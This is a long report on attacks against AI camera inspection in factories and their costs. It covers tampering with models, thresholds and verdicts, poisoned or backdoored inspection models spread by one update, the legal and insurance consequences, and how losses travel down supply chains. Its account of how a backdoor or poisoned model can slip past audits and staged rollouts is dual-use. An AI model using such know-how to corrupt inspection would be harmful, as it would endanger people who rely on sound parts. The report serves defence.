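A signature on the model file can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the plant approved the file. The signature should also cover the threshold, the size rules and the software that prepares the images, because an attacker can cause escapes by changing any of these without changing the model.

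An attacker could also change the model's verdict on its way to the machine that removes rejected parts, without altering the image or the model. *What A Mirror Reveals About Testing Robots* (Or, 2026) recommends that manufacturers separately record what a model detected, what the controller commanded and what actually happened. On an inspection line, comparing these records would reveal a part that the model rejected but the machine let through. If the attacker has fooled the model into accepting a faulty part, all three records will show the part as good and the comparison won't catch it.

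### Inspection by the customer

A manufacturer can't rely on its customers to find defects it missed. CLEPA's *Quality assurance agreements* (2025), a set of example terms from the European association of car-parts suppliers, asks the customer to check delivered goods only for quantity, identity and visible external damage. The customer must report other defects once it finds them in the normal course of business. These terms aren't binding, and customers may agree to stricter checks for critical parts.

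A check for visible damage might reveal a dented housing, but probably not a hairline crack or a faulty part inside a sealed assembly. If the customer also tested 50 random parts a day as thoroughly as the plant does, discovering the narrow attack would take about half as long, or 50 days. Without such tests, the fault may go unnoticed until a part doesn't fit on the assembly line or fails in use.

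CLEPA's terms also require suppliers to keep enough records to limit the number of affected parts when a problem appears. If a plant stores images by serial number, it could run a trusted model on the images of everything shipped since the attack began and recall only the parts the model rejects. This works if the attacker changed the threshold or the model. If the attacker altered the images before the plant stored them, or hid the defects from the camera, the stored images can't show that any part is sound, and someone has to inspect the physical parts.

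## What escaped defects cost the manufacturer, and who pays

When a plant learns that it has shipped faulty parts, its first expense is finding them. Staff stop deliveries and recheck everything in the warehouse, then parts in transit and in customers' stock. The plant also has to make replacements, often on overtime, and may send them by air because customers are waiting. Customers then charge the plant for their own sorting and rework, and sometimes for lost production.

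Costs rise again once the parts reach the public. Under warranty, the manufacturer repairs products as they fail, but in a recall it also has to trace and repair products that still work. Injury claims and fines may follow years later. Lost orders are the hardest cost to measure, because customers rarely explain why they bought elsewhere.

Some of these costs depend on how many parts are suspect, and others on how many are actually faulty:

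cost = r × S + h × F

Here S is the number of suspect parts and r is the cost of rechecking or replacing one. F is the number of faulty parts that the attack released, and h is the average harm each one does, including repairs, claims and fines. An attacker who wants to hurt the manufacturer can increase either S or F.

### The price of a narrow attack

The narrow attack described earlier hides one rare type of fault on the example line. By the time an audit discovers the attack, about 267,000 parts are suspect. The table is based on an assumed cost of €5 to recheck each part.

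| Attack and audit | Suspect parts | Cost of rechecking | Extra faulty parts | Cost per extra faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 50 audited a day | 267,000 | €1,335,000 | 53 | about €25,000 |
| Narrow, plant waits for a second find | 534,000 | €2,670,000 | 106 | about €25,000 |
| Narrow, 200 audited a day | 68,000 | €340,000 | 13 | about €26,000 |
| Broad, 50 audited a day | 6,900 | €34,500 | 68 | about €510 |

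The cost per faulty part is nearly the same in the first three rows because the hidden fault affects about one shipped part in 5,000, so finding each one takes about 5,000 checks, which cost €25,000 at €5 each. The broad attack releases slightly more faulty parts but costs far less to clean up. It becomes more expensive only if each faulty part causes more than about €87,000 of harm, which is unlikely for a scratched housing but quite possible for a brake component.

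Inspecting 267,000 parts at ten seconds each takes about 740 hours, which at €40 an hour comes to 11 cents a part. The rest of the €5 has to cover transport, unpacking, repacking and record-keeping. That €5 may be too much for loose parts in a tray, but it is far too little for a part already built into a machine. If a tenth of the suspect parts were in finished products and each cost €200 to replace, the total would rise from €1.3 million to about €6.5 million, with four-fifths of it spent on those replacements.

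A larger audit would save about €1 million per narrow attack by finding the fault sooner. Auditing 150 more parts a day at €5 per part costs about €274,000 a year, so the audit would pay for itself only if such a fault occurred at least once every three and a half years or so. At €1 per part, which is more realistic for parts still in the plant, it would pay for itself if one occurred every 18 years. Few plants can expect an attack that often, but the same audit also finds faults that inspection misses by accident.

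### Attacks that make good parts fail

An attacker can also make the station reject good parts. Suppose the example line's false-reject rate rises from 0.5% to 10%, so that the station rejects about 258 more good parts a day. If each part costs €20 to make and the plant scraps them all, it loses about €5,200 a day. At that rate, the losses would take more than eight months to match the rechecking cost of the narrow attack. The plant would notice long before then, because total rejects would jump from about 40 a day to nearly 300. It also still has the rejected parts and can use a different inspection method to identify the good ones.

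Stopping the line to look for the cause could cost more than the scrap. In August 2018, a computer virus disrupted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for three days, at a loss of NT$2.6 billion (roughly $85 million at the time), according to its 2019 annual report. The virus affected computer systems and production tools, and the report doesn't mention inspection, so the figure shows only what a short stoppage can cost a very large plant.

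Frequent false rejects may also frustrate staff into raising the threshold, which loosens inspection. An attacker could therefore cause false rejects as a way to get faulty parts shipped.

### What real defects have cost

There is no confirmed attack on a production line's inspection to study, so we have to estimate the scale of the losses from ordinary defects. TSMC (2019) traced one such defect to a supplier's batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print circuits. A component of the batch had been treated wrongly, which created a foreign polymer. TSMC noticed the problem only when the affected wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) gave an abnormal yield.

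Accounts of TSMC's loss differ by a factor of five. Xenoss' *AI quality control in manufacturing* (2025), a software vendor's article, gives $550 million as the direct cost of "product recalls". In TSMC's own statement, $550 million is the expected reduction in first-quarter revenue, which the company expected to make up in the second quarter. The loss in its accounts was NT$3.4 billion, about $110 million. The incident also wasn't mainly a recall, because the defect had escaped at TSMC's chemical supplier and TSMC scrapped the affected wafers to protect the quality of its deliveries.

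Camera inspection of a container of photoresist could hardly have revealed the polymer. Optical inspection of the wafers might have given an earlier warning. TSMC afterwards strengthened its inspection during production and its control of incoming materials.

The battery defects in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 also reached the public without any attack on inspection, and Samsung at first misjudged their cause. Phones began catching fire soon after their launch in August 2016. Samsung blamed one supplier's batteries and exchanged the phones for ones with another supplier's batteries, but these caught fire too. Humrick (2017) explains in *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* that the first battery's pouch was too tight at one corner and bent the electrodes. In the second battery, poor welding left sharp points that could cause a short circuit, and some samples lacked a piece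 of insulating tape.

Samsung had tested the Galaxy Note 7's batteries in its own laboratory. The US wireless industry's trade body had certified the lab, but Samsung was the only manufacturer to use an in-house lab for this approval, according to Fortune (2016). A spokesperson said the company's labs had found no problem with either the original or the replacement phones (IBTimes UK, *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*).

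Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017) reports that the failure cut Samsung's operating profit by $5.3 billion. Samsung had sold about 3 million of the phones, so it lost nearly $1,800 on each, about twice the retail price. *Samsung Note 7 recall to cost at least $5.3 billion* (Lee, 2016) attributes about $3 billion of the total to discontinuing the phone. US authorities had received 96 reports of overheating, or about one for every 20,000 phones under recall there. As with the narrow attack, most of the cost came from products that might have been faulty.

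An ordinary camera looking at the sealed battery would have missed both faults, but a camera inside the battery factory might have caught the missing tape or a badly shaped weld before the pouch was closed. After the recall, Samsung introduced its *8-Point Battery Safety Check*, which includes X-raying batteries and taking them apart to examine the welds and tape. A plant under attack could also have a failed exchange if its engineers blame a lamp for escapes that tampering caused, because the replacement parts would go through the same compromised station.

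Takata's airbags did the most harm of the four. The Japanese company used ammonium nitrate to inflate them, and years of heat and humidity could make the chemical burn too violently and burst its metal container. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, where the recalls cover about 67 million inflators. Takata staff gave carmakers false test data, as Kobe Steel's staff did with their customers, and nobody hacked an inspection system.

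In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice. Of this, $25 million was a fine, $850 million was for carmakers and $125 million was for injured people. Takata filed for bankruptcy the same year, which left carmakers to pay for much of the recalls.

No camera could have seen how the propellant would age, but another, smaller defect involved an automatic check. In a 2013 report to NHTSA, Takata stated that a press at its plant in Washington State could automatically reject propellant wafers that it hadn't compressed enough, but that an operator could switch this function off. Some badly pressed wafers may have got through that way.

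Pratt & Whitney, a subsidiary of the aerospace company RTX, makes engine disks from powdered metal, and some of the powder contained anomalies that can lead to cracks. This was a production fault, not an attack. In March 2020 a disk failed on a Vietnam Airlines jet, and the crew aborted the takeoff. Aviation Week's *Material Defect Prompts PW1100G-JM Inspection Mandate* quotes the US aviation regulator, the FAA, as blaming "an undetected subsurface material defect". Surface inspection by camera could not have found it, and the FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2024) requires ultrasonic inspection.

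The number of suspect engines grew as the investigation went on. Early analysis found fewer than ten affected engines on US-registered aircraft. A later FAA proposal covered up to 189, and in September 2023 RTX (2023) announced 600 to 700 additional engine removals worldwide by the end of 2026. The FAA's final directive excludes parts that Pratt & Whitney could trace through production records to powder made before November 2015 or after September 2021, which left nearly six years of powder suspect.

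RTX took a $2.9 billion charge for its 51% share of the engine programme. RTX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) explains that most of it was expected compensation to customers for grounded aircraft, and the rest extra maintenance. By June 2026, RTX still had $0.4 billion set aside for compensation and expected an elevated number of grounded aircraft through the end of the year. Shareholders also sued over how it disclosed the problem. A court dismissed the main case in 2025, and the plaintiffs appealed.

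These cases show that the cost of a small component can be tiny compared with the cost of whatever contains it. They can't show what an attack on a camera would cost. A camera couldn't have detected most of the faults, and people choose famous recalls as examples because they were so expensive.

### Does the cost rise tenfold at each stage?

A defect plausibly costs more to fix the later it is found, but there is little support for a fixed multiple, such as the tenfold increase per stage that quality managers often cite (for example, €1 at the machine, €10 at final inspection and €100 at the customer).

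The NASA study *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004) found that fixing a requirements error in a large engineering project cost 7 to 16 times as much during manufacturing as at the start, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much during operation. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies and colleagues, 2016) looked for the same effect in 171 software projects and found no consistent increase. Together, these results make a universal factor of ten hard to defend, although neither study is about faulty parts on a production line.

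Scaled up from RTX's 51% share to the whole programme, the charge comes to about $5.7 billion, or $8 million to $9.5 million for each additional engine removal. The FAA estimated that a replacement disk cost about $170,000, so the charge per removal is roughly 50 times the price of one disk. The comparison is loose, since an engine may need several new parts and the charge includes compensation to airlines. It is unclear how many "stages" lie between a forged disk and a grounded aircraft, and unless a stage is defined, the rule can fit almost any result.

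In the priced example, both attacks let the same kind of part reach the same stage, but finding a faulty part costs about €510 after the broad attack and €25,000 after the narrow one. The only reason for the difference is that faulty parts are rarer after the narrow attack. A plant would therefore do better to estimate its own costs from the number of parts it ships before it discovers the problem and the work needed to reach them.

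### Contracts and insurance

The company that made the mistake doesn't always pay for it. Samsung's mobile chief, quoted by Rappler (2017), ruled out suing the battery makers because Samsung was responsible for verifying the parts it used. Samsung had also supplied the batteries' specifications, which would have complicated a claim. RTX shared its loss with partners in the engine programme, and Takata's bankruptcy limited what its customers could recover.

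In an ordinary supply contract, the supplier is liable for parts that don't meet the specification, whether or not it was careless. A cyberattack is a weak excuse, because the supplier normally controls its own inspection. But under the UN convention on international sales, which applies to many cross-border contracts unless the parties exclude it, the buyer must report a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the problem, and normally within two years of delivery. A supplier that knew about the defect and didn't disclose it can't rely on these limits, which matters if its own managers arranged the attack.

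The plant may want to recover the loss from the vendor of its inspection system, but their contract will often exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability near the purchase price. If the cap equals the purchase price, a plant that paid €100,000 for a station could recover at most €100,000 of the €1.3 million in the example. It would also have to prove that the vendor caused the fault, which requires the logs and trusted model copy discussed earlier.

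Insurance divides the loss between several policies, and an attack on inspection can fall between them:

- Product liability insurance typically pays when a product injures someone or damages other property. It usually excludes the cost of recalling the product and of replacing the faulty part itself.
- Recall insurance covers notification, transport, disposal and sometimes replacement. Many policies require a risk of injury or property damage, so a purely cosmetic defect may not qualify. Some exclude losses that begin with a cyberattack.
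- Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, data recovery, extortion and interrupted business. It commonly excludes injury and physical damage, and may exclude recalls.

The narrow attack may fall outside all three policies. Rechecking 267,000 parts injures nobody, so the first policy may not pay. The recall insurer may attribute the loss to the cyberattack, and the cyber insurer may treat the rechecking as a product cost. Policies differ widely, so a plant should ask its insurers about this exact scenario before it has to make a claim.

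Whether an insurer pays can also depend on who the attacker was. An insurer may refuse a claim if senior managers knew that faulty goods were shipping. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's functioning or security. Sabotage at a single factory would probably not be that severe, but proving who was behind it could delay payment.

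### Injury claims under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the national laws that implement it, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, and it no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

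A manufacturer can't use an attack on its inspection system as a defence, because the directive doesn't reduce its liability when a third party contributed to the damage. It also can't argue that the defect arose later, since the part was already faulty when it shipped. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that argument fails for a crack that the camera would have caught if nobody had tampered with it.

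Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if it refuses. Stored images, threshold logs and audit results could become evidence in an injury case. The manufacturer may be able to use them to limit the number of suspect parts, but they may also show that it ignored a warning. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, which is longer than many plants keep images.

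It is less clear whether an injured person could also sue the vendor of the inspection software. The software is a product, but it isn't part of the item that caused the injury, so its connection to the injury is indirect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used solely for business, so a factory must still rely on its contract to recover rechecking costs from a vendor.

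### What security law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model err.

An ordinary inspection station is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The act uses that label for AI in listed fields, such as recruitment and policing, and for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside body's approval. A camera that checks syringes before sale isn't part of the syringe. The station could become high-risk if the plant used its results to evaluate individual workers, because monitoring employees' performance is one of the listed uses. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December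 2027 for the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A plant can still copy Article 15's list into its purchasing requirements.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers a typical inspection station with a motor and a reject arm. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Because the regulation addresses danger from the machine itself, it covers an attack that makes the reject arm strike an operator, but generally not one that stops the arm from rejecting a cracked part.

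The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) applies more directly to inspection because it covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including nearly every modern inspection station. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of these products must protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, control access and supply security updates. These duties cover the image link, the model file and the threshold, but do little to prevent attacks that use a sticker on a part or training images that an authorised employee has mislabelled.

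Vendors already have one duty under that act. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The act applies to products supplied to the market, so a manufacturer that builds a station solely for its own use is probably outside it, even if the purchased cameras and software are covered. Its customers can still require the same protections in the supply contract.

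## How a quality failure disrupts the supply chain

When a manufacturer stops deliveries because its inspection has been passing faulty parts, its customers also have to set aside the suspect parts they already have. A customer can then run out of usable parts even though nothing is wrong with its own factory.

The customer first uses up any stock that isn't suspect, then looks for another source. It normally has to approve a substitute before building it into a product, which means measuring samples, trying them on the production line and testing the finished product. If this takes longer than the stock lasts, the customer stops its line. It then has no immediate use for the product's other parts, so it postpones those orders, and suppliers that did nothing wrong lose sales.

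Some companies keep so little stock that a disruption at a supplier stops their production almost immediately. In March 2022, a cyberattack on a single parts supplier stopped 14 Toyota plants in Japan for a day (권 and 황, 2026, *사이버 공격에 멈춘 LG엔솔 글로벌 공장…해외선 수주간 생산 차질*).

### A €20 part that stops a production line

Suppose that the example line supplies a company that builds 400 machines a day. Each machine needs one of the line's parts, which costs €20, and the customer loses €300 for every machine it can't build. It keeps ten days of stock, or 4,000 parts, and needs six weeks to approve a substitute. Both companies work every day. The customer's line stops for

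days stopped = R − B

where R is the number of days until good parts arrive from any source and B is the number of days its usable stock lasts. If B is larger than R, the line doesn't stop.

| Event | Usable stock | Wait for good parts | Days stopped | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the supplier's plant | 10 days | 42 days | 32 | €3.84 million |
| Quality failure, all stock suspect | 0 days | 42 days | 42 | €5.04 million |
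| Quality failure, rechecked parts available after three days | 0 days | 3 days | 3 | €360,000 |
| The same, but records clear three-quarters of the stock | 7.5 days | 3 days | 0 | none |

After the fire, the customer loses €3.84 million because it lacks parts worth €256,000. The quality failure in the second row costs more because it also removes the stock meant to cover an interruption.

The six-week wait matters only if nobody can quickly separate good parts from faulty ones. At ten seconds each, one person could inspect the 4,000 parts in about 11 hours, so most of the three days in the third row would be spent agreeing on a method and moving the parts. But a quick visual check can't rule out a crack beneath the surface or a weakness that appears only after months of use.

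The customer may be stopping its line over very few faulty parts. The narrow attack described earlier hides a fault in about one part in 5,000, so 4,000 parts contain fewer than one hidden fault on average. The customer can reasonably keep working if the fault is a scratch, but if it could make a brake fail, the customer has to find the faulty part or prove that there isn't one.

### Tracing parts to shrink the hold

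A number on each part or tray can link the parts to a record of when, where and from what material the supplier made them. Suppose the hidden fault can come from only one of four moulds and every part carries its mould's number. The supplier then has to recheck only about 67,000 of the 267,000 parts that the narrow attack makes suspect. This saves about €1 million at the €5 per part assumed earlier. The customer can release about 3,000 of its 4,000 parts, which keeps its line running while people recheck the rest.

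When someone has tampered with inspection, batch numbers alone may not identify the suspect parts, because one batch may pass through several stations. Which parts are suspect also depends on the station that inspected each one, the version of the model it used and the threshold it applied. If the supplier records these details for every part, and only one station ran the altered model, the supplier can clear the parts that the other stations inspected.

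Tracing fails if the customer has mixed several deliveries in one bin. If the attacker can edit the records, a false date in the change log could also lead the supplier to clear the wrong parts. The supplier has to know the cause of the failure before it can narrow the hold. It is safer to hold everything at first and release parts as the evidence comes in, because a customer that has used wrongly cleared parts may have to take its products apart again.

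### What disasters show about spreading losses

Economists have studied how losses spread between companies by looking at natural disasters, which hit some companies and not others regardless of how well they are run. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed listed US companies from 1978 to 2013, a period with 41 disasters that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. They could tell who supplied whom because US rules require listed companies to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales. They excluded suppliers and customers with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, since the same disaster might have hit both.

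After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10%. The suppliers in the data accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' production costs, so the damage was far out of proportion to the purchases, as with the €20 part. The damage peaked three to four quarters after the disaster. Sales growth didn't rise above its usual rate afterwards, which suggests that customers lost the sales rather than postponed them. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that customers lost $2.40 of sales for every dollar that the suppliers lost.

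The effect depended heavily on how hard the supplier was to replace. If the supplier's industry mostly made differentiated goods, rather than standard ones that many companies sell, the customer's growth fell by 5.0 points. Otherwise it fell by only 0.2. The difference was smaller when specialisation was measured by the supplier's research spending or patents. Customers' growth then fell by 3.9 points if the supplier was specialised and by about 2 points if it was not.

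Sales growth at the customers' other suppliers also fell, by 3.8 points, nearly as much as at the suppliers the disaster had hit. A company can therefore be threatened by the troubles of a competitor that shares its suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat quote Ford's chief executive, who told a US Senate committee in 2008 that the collapse of a domestic rival would endanger Ford because their supplier networks overlapped by 80%.

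Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake further along the chain. They used a credit agency's records on about 750,000 firms to count how many business links separated each firm from the disaster area. They compared the sales growth of closer firms with that of firms at least five links away, excluding firms based in the four worst-hit prefectures.

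In the year after the earthquake, growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among customers of firms in the disaster area and 2.8 points lower among those customers' own customers. It was 3.1 points lower among the affected firms' suppliers and 2.1 points lower among those suppliers' own suppliers. These figures may be somewhat high, because some of these firms may have had plants in the disaster area themselves. When Carvalho and colleagues looked only at firms with a single plant, growth was 2.3 points lower for both direct customers and direct suppliers. Power cuts don't explain the result, because the pattern was similar in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency and supply stayed normal.

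The disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points, according to an economic model. Without business links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the cut in the model would have been 0.21 points.

In a column for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat write that their results plausibly extend to other problems at a single company, such as strikes. Their main finding seems to apply to quality failures too, because these also remove a part that the customer may be unable to replace. The percentages apply much less well, because a disaster can damage buildings and cut off power, while a supplier with a corrupted model might return to manual inspection within days. A disaster at the supplier also doesn't affect parts already delivered, whereas a quality failure can make the customer's whole stock unusable.

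Both studies also measure sales over quarters or years, so a three-day stoppage that the customer made up with overtime would hardly affect their results. The GDP estimate is the least applicable because the earthquake struck more than 20,000 of the firms in the data at once.

### Two cyberattacks that halted production

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyber incidents in Britain, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 UK organisations. The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to the security news site teiss. These figures come from a model, not from company accounts. The centre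 is an independent non-profit, but DW reports that the insurance industry funds it.

More than half of the cost fell on JLR, which leaves less than £950 million for everyone else, or under £190,000 per organisation on average. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* puts JLR's loss from halted production at £540 million, but its share of the total cost implies a loss of more than £950 million. The larger figure may include other costs, such as rebuilding computer systems.

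Even a modest loss can be dangerous for a small supplier that must pay wages while its main customer buys nothing. JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, which DW says was meant to help the suppliers more than JLR itself. JLR also offered qualifying suppliers cash in advance while production restarted (JLR, 2025).

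The South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution recovered much faster. On 6 December 2026 it detected an apparent attempt to install ransomware at its Ochang plant, and two and a half hours later it disconnected its networks worldwide. This stopped all 15 of its plants, in six countries. Seven US plants were running again after about 32 hours, and 13 of the 15 after 49 hours, according to 황 (2026), in *LG엔솔, 이틀 만에 생산시설 15곳 중 13곳 재가동⋯中·인니 2곳 남아*. The last plant, in China, restarted after 87 hours, according to 박 (2026), in *LG에너지솔루션, 87시간 만에 15개 공장 재가동…수사 본격화[종합]*.

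On 9 December, LG Energy said it had found no stolen data and no loss of control over its plants, but that it was too early to estimate the lost output (The Korea Times, *LG Energy's battery plants all back online after cyberattack*, 2026). A securities firm quoted in Lee's *AI era exposes vulnerabilities in manufacturing sector* (2026) estimated that shutting all 15 plants for three days would disrupt up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue. The restart times suggest a lower figure, because the plants were idle for about 42 hours on average. If they were equally productive, that corresponds to roughly 185 billion won ($140 million).

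Much of that revenue may only be delayed. A company representative told 박 that plants able to ship from existing stock might have suffered no loss. According to Joule Post's *LG Energy Solution Cyberattack Shuts 15 Battery Plants, 10 Back Online* (2026), however, battery plants hold little finished stock, and carmakers can't switch to another company's cells within weeks. If so, a stoppage as long as JLR's would have been far more serious for LG's customers.

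### When a hidden failure is worse than a shutdown

JLR and LG Energy Solution discovered their problems within hours or days, and the products they had already delivered were not in doubt. When an attacker corrupts an inspection system instead, the plant keeps delivering parts that may be defective, and its customers keep building them into their products.

A customer that builds 400 machines a day and holds ten days of good stock would run out of that stock if an attack shut down its supplier for five weeks. It would then stop production for 25 days and lose €3 million.

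Now suppose the attacker leaves the supplier running but corrupts its inspection. If the customer uses its oldest parts first, each part waits ten days on the shelf, so an attack that the supplier discovers within ten days leaves no suspect parts in finished machines. Each day after that adds 400 finished machines with suspect parts, which cost €80,000 to fix at €200 per replacement. If discovery takes longer than about 43 days, the hidden attack costs more than the five-week shutdown, including the cost of a three-day stop for rechecking.

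The narrow attack takes 99 days on average to discover. By then, the customer has built about 35,600 machines with suspect parts, only about seven of which contain the hidden fault, and its costs come to about €7.5 million. The broad attack takes only 2.5 days to discover, so all the suspect parts are still in stock.

The result also depends on how serious the fault is. If it is a cosmetic mark, the customer would leave the finished machines alone, and the hidden attack would cost it little. If the fault could injure someone, the customer might have to replace every part, and the faulty parts could do harm before the attack is discovered. A short shutdown may cost the customer nothing, since ten days of stock would cover LG Energy Solution's 87 hours. A shutdown is likely to be worse than a hidden attack if it lasts for weeks, if customers hold little stock, or if the plant would have discovered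 the attack quickly.

The same intrusion can cause both kinds of harm. In an article by 권 and 황, Park Chul-wan, a professor at Seojeong University, warns that running an automated plant without checking whether an attack has changed its process settings could do more damage than stopping it. The same applies to inspection thresholds. 황 notes that a battery plant restarting after a cyberattack has to check its machines, its production software and the integrity of its data. The plant should also compare its inspection model and threshold with trusted copies, because an intruder who planted ransomware could have changed those too.

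### Several plants with the same model

According to 박, LG Energy Solution's Ochang plant is its "mother factory", where it tests new production methods before passing them on to its plants abroad. A company that distributed its inspection models this way could send a poisoned one to every plant in a single update. Suppliers that buy inspection models from the same vendor, or train one together, face the same risk.

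This weakens the usual protection of buying a part from two suppliers. Let p be the chance that one supplier's inspection fails unnoticed in a given year, and β the share of such failures that come from something both suppliers use. The chance that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and the two suppliers fail independently, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the chance rises about 11-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.11%. A customer that requires all its suppliers to use one approved model may get more consistent quality, but it also raises β.

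An easily replaced part can also become hard to replace if its suppliers share an inspection model. By Barrot and Sauvagnat's measure, a problem with one supplier of a standard part should cause little disruption if four others make it, because the customer can switch. But if all five use the compromised model, the customer can't rely on any of them until at least one shows by another method that its parts are good. The customer should therefore ask how a substitute part is inspected before approving it.

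However, sharing a model also gives more people a chance to notice the problem. Suppose that 15 plants like the example line run the same altered model and each audits 50 parts a day. If they pool their results, they find the first part with the narrow attack's hidden fault after about seven days on average, instead of the 99 days one plant would take alone. By then they have shipped about 287,000 parts in total, slightly more than the 267,000 that one plant would ship before its own first find. If each plant instead treats its first find as a local problem and doesn't tell the others, the total could reach about four million. Competing suppliers may hesitate to share such results, so a common customer or the model's vendor may have to collect them.

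A company can limit the damage from an update by installing it at one plant first, running the old model on the same images and examining every part on which the two models disagree. This would probably expose a model that had stopped recognising a fairly common fault, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial. The company could also keep a different vendor's model at some plants. It would have to pay for two systems and explain to customers why the same mark passes at one plant and fails at another, but customers would have a second source of parts that doesn't depend on the first model.
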